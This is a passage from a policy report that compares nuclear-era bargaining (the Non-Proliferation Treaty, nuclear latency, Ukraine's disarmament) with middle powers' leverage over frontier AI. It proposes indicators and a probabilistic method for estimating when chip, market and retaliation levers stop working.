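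Alarm about Soviet technology probably did more than Britain's hydrogen bomb to restore American cooperation. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. Three weeks later, President Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law. Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test came two weeks after that promise. British capability still mattered, because the amended law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, and only Britain qualified.

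The new arrangement was useful only while Britain kept up its own nuclear capability. NonproArchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) quotes a 1980s memo that dates a British halt in testing to 1963–71 and records that Washington then withdrew support from "all but basic technology matters". The dates are inexact, since Britain tested in Nevada in 1964 and 1965, but officials clearly linked American help to British capability. NonproArchive argues that the cooperation now rests mainly on politics. Britain never recovered its general right of consent.

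### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. A treaty would achieve little unless the countries most able to build a bomb, above all West Germany, signed it, and this gave states without the bomb bargaining power.

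In November 1965 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty with an "acceptable balance" of obligations between the two groups. The superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967. These would have lasted indefinitely, and they mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Over the next ten months the non-nuclear states obtained several changes:

- a stronger article on peaceful nuclear technology, which recognises a right to use it and commits those able to help to do so;
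- an article requiring all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament;
- a term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. Italy had been among the critics of an unlimited term.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. Its disarmament article had no deadline or penalty, so the nuclear states could comply by holding talks. The treaty's 25-year term was more useful to the non-nuclear states, because the nuclear states would need their agreement to extend it in 1995.

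The Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for renewal in the spring of 1995, when it had 178 member states. Canada gathered more than 100 sponsors for indefinite extension, already a majority. Indonesia and a small group of other non-aligned countries wanted renewable 25-year periods, which would have preserved renewal as a source of leverage. On 11 May the conference adopted indefinite extension without a vote. Its president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, had avoided a count that would have shown how divided the members were.

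In return, the non-nuclear states got a more thorough review every five years and a set of disarmament principles, including a ban on nuclear tests by the end of 1996 and prompt talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons. Arab states also got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but has never taken effect, negotiations on fissile material have never begun, and no nuclear-weapon-free zone exists in the Middle East. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement on a substantive final document.

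The five recognised nuclear powers thus obtained a permanent commitment in exchange for promises about the future, much as Washington and London had with Belgium. Many non-nuclear states also wanted the treaty to be permanent, because it protected them from their neighbours. But the non-nuclear states no longer had a renewal date to bargain over. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

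### Being able to build a bomb

A state that has not built a nuclear bomb can also bargain with its technical capacity to build one, known as nuclear latency. According to *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018), American intelligence analysts noticed in 1975 that several allies were using their latency to bargain with the United States. Australia, Italy, South Korea and West Germany wanted military help or defence commitments, and Japan wanted the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945.

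*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) explains why more nuclear capacity does not always bring more leverage. A state has to convince Washington that it will build a bomb if refused and that it will stop if its demands are met. As the state gets closer to a bomb, its threat becomes more believable, but its promise to stop becomes less so.

Suppose Washington would lose 100 units if another state acquired nuclear weapons, and a deal would make that less likely. Washington should pay at most 100 units multiplied by the reduction in probability.

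| Capacity | Chance of a bomb without a deal | Chance with a deal | Most a deal is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2% | 3 |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| High | 90% | 70% | 20 |

Volpe finds that the middle range corresponds to the ability to make fissile material, by enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The detailed case studies cover South Korea, Japan and North Korea.

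Japan threatened to keep its civil nuclear programme free of restrictions. In November 1969 President Nixon agreed to return Okinawa, and Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty less than three months later. Nixon also had to worry about protests in Japan and the future of the alliance, so it's hard to say how much Japan's threat contributed to his decision. In the early 1970s South Korea sought a way to produce plutonium, hoping to keep American troops in the country. It gave up a French reprocessing plant in 1976, after Washington called their alliance into question.

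North Korea got more from nuclear bargaining than most states did. In October 1994 it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors, which were never finished. The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea in 2002 with evidence of secret enrichment, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Libya, by contrast, gave up its centrifuges in 2003 in exchange for relief from sanctions. The leverage a state gets from nuclear latency doesn't end at a fixed point, because the state can stop its programme and restart it, but each broken deal makes its next promise harder to believe.

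### Ukraine's settlement

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain independent control of the weapons. Under agreements signed in January and December 1994, Ukraine gave up the warheads in exchange for reactor fuel, American money for dismantling, and assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. The last warheads left in June 1996.

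Ukraine received the fuel and the money. The security assurances did not oblige any country to defend it, and Russia broke them by seizing Crimea in 2014. Compensation delivered while the warheads were being removed proved far more reliable than promises about what other countries would do afterwards.

### How long each lever lasted

| Lever | Peak | Main price obtained | Lever gone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
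| Congolese uranium | 1947 | More revenue for the Congo, later reactor technology | About 1958 | 11 years |
| British help with the bomb | 1941 | Consent right, 1943 | January 1948 | 6 to 7 years |
| Signatures on the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Peaceful technology, disarmament pledge, 25-year term | May 1995 | 27 years |
| North Korea's plutonium programme | 1994 | Fuel oil, promised reactors | Late 2002 | 8 years |
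| Warheads in Ukraine | December 1991 | Fuel, money, assurances | June 1996 | 4½ years |

The start dates are judgements. The British interval, for example, is only four years and five months if counted from the signing of the Quebec Agreement. Leverage from the treaty lasted longest, partly because the non-nuclear states had written the next occasion for using it into the text. North Korea could also bargain again later, so its row covers only the first deal.

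Belgium and Britain both received their best written terms while the Americans were still in a hurry. Afterwards they lost influence faster than access. Britain gave up its consent right over the use of nuclear weapons in 1948 but regained access to design information ten years later. Belgium had its reactor technology by 1955 but never had a say over weapons. This supports the view that a middle power will lose its influence over AI development before it loses its ability to secure access, though two countries are a small sample.

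### How far the comparison with AI holds

The clearest parallel with AI is that the leading country pays to replace its suppliers of a scarce input. American support for uranium mining in 1948 resembles today's subsidies for chip plants, and the mining support took about a decade to work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in the AI chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. Belfield proposes a non-proliferation agreement for chips, under which only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI could import the most advanced ones. The proposal depends on AI progress continuing to require more and more compute.

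If such an agreement copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty, chip-producing middle powers would have good reason to insist on a renewal date that fell before American plants could replace their supply. The non-nuclear states still had something to offer in 1995 because the nuclear powers still wanted their promises, but if the chip agreement came up for renewal in 2040, a Taiwanese veto might be worth little.

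Britain's lead in nuclear research gave it something to trade, but Anderson saw in 1942 that the lead would lose its value once the Americans caught up. European AI companies that trail the frontier by months are in a weaker position than Britain was, because they have no comparable lead to trade.

Commercial demand makes AI different from nuclear technology. Uranium had no market in 1951, and Belgium had promised its ore to two buyers who also set the price. ASML and TSMC sell to customers around the world and can charge far more than their costs. American AI developers also want foreign customers, whereas the 1946 act prohibited even a visit by Belgian researchers. Middle powers should therefore get access to AI more easily than Belgium or Britain got access to nuclear technology. But commercial demand doesn't help a government that wants a halt, because the companies would lose sales by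 agreeing.

Private ownership is a further difficulty for agreements on AI. Roosevelt could promise Churchill a veto because the US government owned the bomb project, and Congress still undid much of the bargain within three years. A president who signed an agreement on AI would be making promises about companies the government doesn't own, and those companies can't guarantee what Congress will do.

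A nuclear test also gives other countries a signal they can detect, so nobody doubted after October 1952 that Britain had a bomb. AI has no equivalent. Developers hold stronger models than they release, and a foreign government may not learn that a capability threshold has passed until well afterwards. The difference is one of degree, since the Soviet test of 1949 took Washington by surprise, though Washington learned of it within weeks.

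Some scholars reject the nuclear comparison more broadly. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is an enabling technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House also rejected the nuclear model in their 2023 article *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Critics commonly point out that AI models are harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone with a copy of a model can duplicate it at almost no cost.

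These objections are strongest against an inspection system modelled on the nuclear one. Horowitz's objection also matters for bargaining, because a technology with thousands of uses will spread through ordinary trade and no single treaty will cover it. The objection about copying is weaker against Belfield, who wants to control chips because they are physical and countable. Neither objection affects the commitment problem, which would arise over any asset that will become less valuable to the stronger side.

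Of the sources of nuclear leverage, latency transfers least well to AI. A country with a modest reactor programme could credibly threaten to extract plutonium, but a country without large amounts of compute can't credibly threaten to build a frontier model. Washington would also fear an allied AI model much less than an allied bomb. The closest equivalent would be the joint project that Leicht priced at $500 billion. A coalition might get better access terms by starting such a project and offering to stop.

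By Volpe's reasoning, the coalition would have to be far enough along for its threat to be believed, but still able to convince others that it would give the project up. A half-built set of data centres might meet both conditions, since the members could open them to inspection or rent them to American developers. But Washington could still end the threat by withholding the chips.

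## Indicators and a method for dating the end of each lever

The Congo's share of American uranium purchases fell for years before Belgium lost its leverage, and anyone with the figures could have predicted the loss. Governments can track similar figures for many of their levers over frontier AI, but not for a capability threshold, which may pass without any outsider noticing.

### What to measure for each lever

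The table below gives at least one indicator for each lever and the level at which a government should conclude that the lever has largely stopped working. These levels are judgements made for this report.

For chips, packaging and memory, the threshold is an American share of 40 percent. At that share, a one-year halt in foreign supply would set American developers back only about six months if their compute would otherwise have tripled that year.

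For market access, the level is 6 percent of the developer's revenue coming from abroad. If the EU supplied half of that, its maximum fine of 3 percent of total turnover would equal a year of the developer's EU sales, and the developer might as well leave.

All the chip levers also weaken if compute grows more slowly. The capacity that companies add each quarter now doubles every nine months, partly because Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's own AI chips in a single quarter, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

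Retaliation hurts less if a country can fall back on a good open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. A lag of a year would be a bad sign because, if the hacking ability of leading models keeps doubling about every seven months, a model that far behind would get through less than a third as much of a simulated attack.

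| Lever | What to measure | Level that would signal loss | Latest value | Who publishes it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's chip plants | American share of the most advanced processors | 40% | No current figure (Taiwan had 92% in a 2021 study) | Nobody regularly | Rising |
| Taiwan's packaging | American share of advanced packaging | 40% | Small, as TSMC does close to 90% | Akimitsu | Little change before 2028 |
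| South Korea's memory | American-made share of high-bandwidth memory | 40% | Small, as Micron makes most of its share in Asia | Company reports | Likely to rise after 2027 |
| All chip levers | Yearly growth of AI compute | 1.5 times | About 2.5 times | Epoch AI | Slower than in 2023 |
| Dutch lithography | Chips on sale from a rival extreme-ultraviolet machine | First commercial sale | None | Company announcements | No change |
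| Rare earths from outside China | China's share of refining | 70% | 85% in 2025 | IEA | Falling |
| Market access | Foreign share of a developer's revenue | 6% | About a third (Anthropic, 2025) | Company filings | Unknown |
| Sites for data centres | Building time compared with the United States | No host faster | Emirates two months faster | Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Unclear |
| Votes on standards | Time to publish a standard, against time for industry to adopt its own | Industry settles first | About three years, against five months | ISO publishes dates, but nobody counts votes won | Already lost for voluntary standards |
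| Access deals | Months between American and foreign release | Longer than the open-weight lag | None for models on general sale | Nobody regularly | Unclear |
| Access deals | Orders that cut off foreigners but spare Americans | One that lasts three months | One in June 2026, lifted within weeks | Press and company statements | Unclear |
| Ability to bear retaliation | Open-weight lag | 12 months | 93 days | Raschka | No clear trend |

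The weakest figure in the table is for Taiwan's chip plants, which may be the most important lever. Taiwan's government could get a better one by asking TSMC how many wafers its Arizona plants make. An outsider could watch where ASML sends its machines, because chipmakers install them a year or more before a new plant reaches full output. A jump in the American share of ASML's revenue, which was about 16 percent in 2025, would show that new American plants are on the way.

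A government that tracks a company's foreign revenue share also needs to know whether the company counts sales through distribution partners by the location of the final customer or of the partner. Eastmoney reports that partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales.

As China's share of refining falls, Beijing's threats get weaker, but Australia and Malaysia also have less to offer Washington, because more countries can supply what they sell.

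### Measuring the open-weight lag

Published estimates of the open-weight lag range from about two to seven months. Much of the disagreement comes from when people measure and what they test.

Raschka measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first day a closed model with an equal or better score was on public sale and the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open release. To see a trend, a government should compare lags on the day of release. On that day, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. These figures vary too much to show whether the gap is closing.

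A government that has promised Washington to avoid Chinese technology would have a fallback about three months older than if it were free to use Kimi, because Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. A similar projection has already failed, which is a reason for caution about these trends.

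In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap between open-source and frontier models on one popular index, and the line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin did not believe the date. The same analysis across 18 benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no change over the period. On 3 December, the gap on a related index was 93 days, according to Raschka.

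Open models lag further in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the open model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the lag may now be shorter. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites the institute's July estimate of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It finds that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July.

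The institute's new test also gives a rough idea of how long an American cut-off can deny foreigners a particular ability. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and that month Washington ordered the company to withhold it and one other model from foreigners. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro just under five months after Mythos 5's release. Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Washington could keep foreigners behind for longer only by withholding each new model.

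### A method for dating the end of a lever

The method that follows is this reference's own. A lever ends at the earliest of three dates:

end = min(S, T − b, R)

- **S** is the substitution date. From then on, the target could replace enough of the supply, soon enough, that a cut-off would cost it less than conceding.
- **T** is the date when the leading state crosses a capability threshold and no longer needs the supply. The time to bite, **b**, comes off this date because a threat that takes two years to hurt is useless in the last two years before the threshold. The target can simply wait.
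- **R** is the date when the government can no longer afford the retaliation, for example because its hospitals and banks depend on American models.

A government should work out S and T separately for each demand it might make. Washington would give up much more by slowing AI development than by granting access, so both dates probably come earlier for a demand to slow down.

Nobody can know the three dates in advance, but a government can estimate the chance that each arrives in a given year. Suppose the yearly chances are 15 percent for substitution, 20 percent for the capability threshold and 10 percent for unaffordable retaliation. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. If the three are independent and the threat bites at once, the chance that the lever survives a year is

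0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.612

or about 61 percent. It is 0.612² or 37 percent after two years, and 23 percent after three. The median is the time t at which 0.612^t equals one half, about 1.4 years. No single danger looks alarming here, yet the lever is more likely than not to be gone within eighteen months.

The three dangers are linked, because rapid AI progress would bring the threshold closer, help American engineers replace foreign parts and make foreign users more dependent on American models. When dangers tend to arrive together, more years have none, so multiplying the separate chances of survival understates the overall chance.

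Suppose, for example, that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. The yearly chances are 25, 35 and 15 percent if it is fast, and 5 percent each if it is slow. The averages are still 15, 20 and 10 percent, but the lever now has a 35 percent chance of lasting three years, up from 23 percent. In the extreme case where substitution and retaliation too severe to bear happen only in years when the threshold also arrives, the lever has an 80 percent chance of surviving each year and a median life of about three years.

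A long delay before a threat hurts has the opposite effect. If the delay is two years, the threat works today only if the leading state won't cross the threshold in that time. The chance of that is 0.80², or 64 percent, so the lever has a 36 percent chance of being useless already, although its holder would see no sign of this. The median falls from 1.4 years to about six months.

| Years from now | Chances independent, threat bites at once | Progress either fast or slow, threat bites at once | Chances independent, threat takes two years to bite |
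|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 1 | 61% | 64% | 39% |
| 2 | 37% | 45% | 24% |
| 3 | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| Median | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 6 months |

Lithography may not give middle powers their most durable lever, despite the common view that it does. The machines are the hardest thing in the supply chain to replace, so substitutes are far away, but a ban on new machines takes a year or more to hurt. If AI reaches a capability threshold before substitutes arrive, a Dutch threat could expire before a Taiwanese one that works within weeks. Withdrawing servicing would do damage sooner, so the Dutch lever would last longer.

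The same arithmetic gives a lever different lifetimes for demanding access and for influencing development. If the 20 percent yearly chance that a threshold ends the lever applies to a demand for a slowdown, the chance for a demand for access might be only 5 percent. The lever's chance of lasting a year for access is then 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 73 percent, and its median lifetime is 2.2 years.

A lever's survival is also evidence about how long it will last. In the example with fast or slow progress, if the lever is still working after a year, the chance that progress is slow rises from 50 to 67 percent, so the government should expect the lever to last longer than it first thought.

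Assuming the same chance every year makes more sense for the capability threshold, about which little is known, than for substitution, because a chip plant replaces no Taiwanese supply until it opens. Where companies have announced an opening date, a government should start from that date and allow for delay. If a new plant followed the pattern of the five American plants considered earlier, it would have a 20 percent chance of opening on schedule and an 80 percent chance of opening no more than about two years late.

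### How governments lose the ability to restrain AI

The fullest published list of ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development is in *The Closing Window* (August 2026), by Peter Barnett of MIRI. The paper assumes a system like the treaty MIRI proposes, which would ban large training runs and have inspectors monitor the chips. It identifies fifteen developments that would undermine such a system and rates how far each could be reversed.

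| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | States or developers defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | – |
| Limits on training | – | Developers learn to train across many small sites, or limits on research fail | Training becomes more efficient, or new methods need far less of it |
| Dangerous models | – | – | A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases one that runs without people |
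| Politics | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, or nobody will punish violations | Society comes to depend on AI, or relations between states change | – |

The paper covers governments in general but focuses on Washington and Beijing, which it expects to make the agreement and bring in their allies. Several of its fifteen developments would also end a middle power's leverage. For example, buyers could turn to other suppliers if chip production spreads to more countries, and retaliation would become too harmful to the middle power itself if its society depends on AI.

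More efficient training is the most serious threat to chip suppliers' leverage. The paper cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would fit under the proposed treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in about four years at the low estimate and just over one year at the high one. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller groups of chips. Cutting off chip supplies would also do less to keep anyone from reaching a given level of ability, though companies racing for the lead would still want as many chips as they could get.

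A cut-off would do even less once a dangerous model exists. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a handful can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A middle power that wants to prevent such a model therefore has to act before a developer trains it.

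Barnett warns that "there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return", and therefore advises governments to act early. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. The indicators in the table above do not remove this problem, because nearly all of them track substitution and dependence and give little information about the threshold.

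The paper recommends that middle powers act early through cheap measures that keep the option of restraint open, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production in few places and requiring developers to report what their models can do. It does not recommend that suppliers carry out threats. An early cut-off would give Washington a reason to build more plants of its own, which would speed up the spread of production that those measures are meant to prevent.

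The paper also treats a more multipolar world as a danger, because Washington and Beijing could no longer simply bring their allies along if fewer states were clearly aligned with either. A middle power that plays one side against the other may get better terms for itself but make a general agreement harder to reach.

### How far to trust such dates

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments that company leaders expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

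| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
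| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution of a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers found extreme, was among the most accurate predictions, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described.

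These misses share a cause, so they shouldn't be counted as separate evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI progress. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Forecasters who guessed that it would partly fade then underestimated progress on nearly every question. Todd corrected for this at the end of 2025, and Todd's later forecasts improved. A government that moves a recent forecast several years earlier, to be safe, might be correcting a mistake that the forecaster has already fixed.

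Forecasts of factory construction tend to err in the other direction, since four of the five American plants fell behind schedule. A government that relied on company announcements for factories and on older expert surveys for AI could be badly misled by both errors. It would prepare for American plants to end its leverage when a capability threshold might end it sooner.

The evidence on delays is also thin. Four of the five plants were late, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of delay from about 28 to more than 99 percent. The plants are not independent either, because they drew on the same pool of American construction workers and subsidies.

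The nine completed cases of oil, mineral and nuclear leverage described earlier provide a check on the invented chances in the worked example. They lasted between five months and 27 years, with a median of about six and a half years. A lever with that median has about a 10 percent chance of ending each year, compared with 39 percent in the example. The difference comes partly from the capability threshold, which has no real counterpart in the historical cases. But the true historical median was probably shorter. People remember these nine cases because a government used its leverage and something notable followed, while levers that lapsed unused left little trace.

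The results also depend heavily on the inputs. Halving all three invented chances would make the median about three years, and doubling them would make it about eight months. Few governments have enough evidence today to tell these cases apart, so the method is more useful for ranking levers and showing which estimate matters most than for predicting the year a lever will end.

### Getting better estimates

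No published forecast or set of forecasting questions appears to address when middle powers will lose their leverage over AI. The closest is LEAP, a panel through which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI progress. Its questions could help date a capability threshold, but they do not cover substitution or retaliation.

Such forecasts have become much cheaper to get. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, while specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. A foreign ministry could put the same questions to several of them every month and watch for changes. Suitable questions would have a deadline and an answer that nobody could dispute:

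- Will TSMC begin volume production at its third Arizona plant before 2030?
- Will any company sell chips made on an extreme-ultraviolet machine that ASML did not build before 2032?
- Will the IEA put China's share of rare-earth refining below 80 percent for any year up to 2028?
- Will Washington bar foreigners, but not Americans, from a released model for more than 90 days before 2028?

Bargaining also raises harder, conditional questions, such as whether Washington would grant access parity if Taiwan stopped shipping chips for a month. Alexander lists such questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, and they are hard to score because the condition usually never occurs. The closest evidence would come from smaller disputes. For example, if the Dutch government's objections to the MATCH Act change the final text, other suppliers will learn something about how much Washington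 will give up to keep them cooperative.
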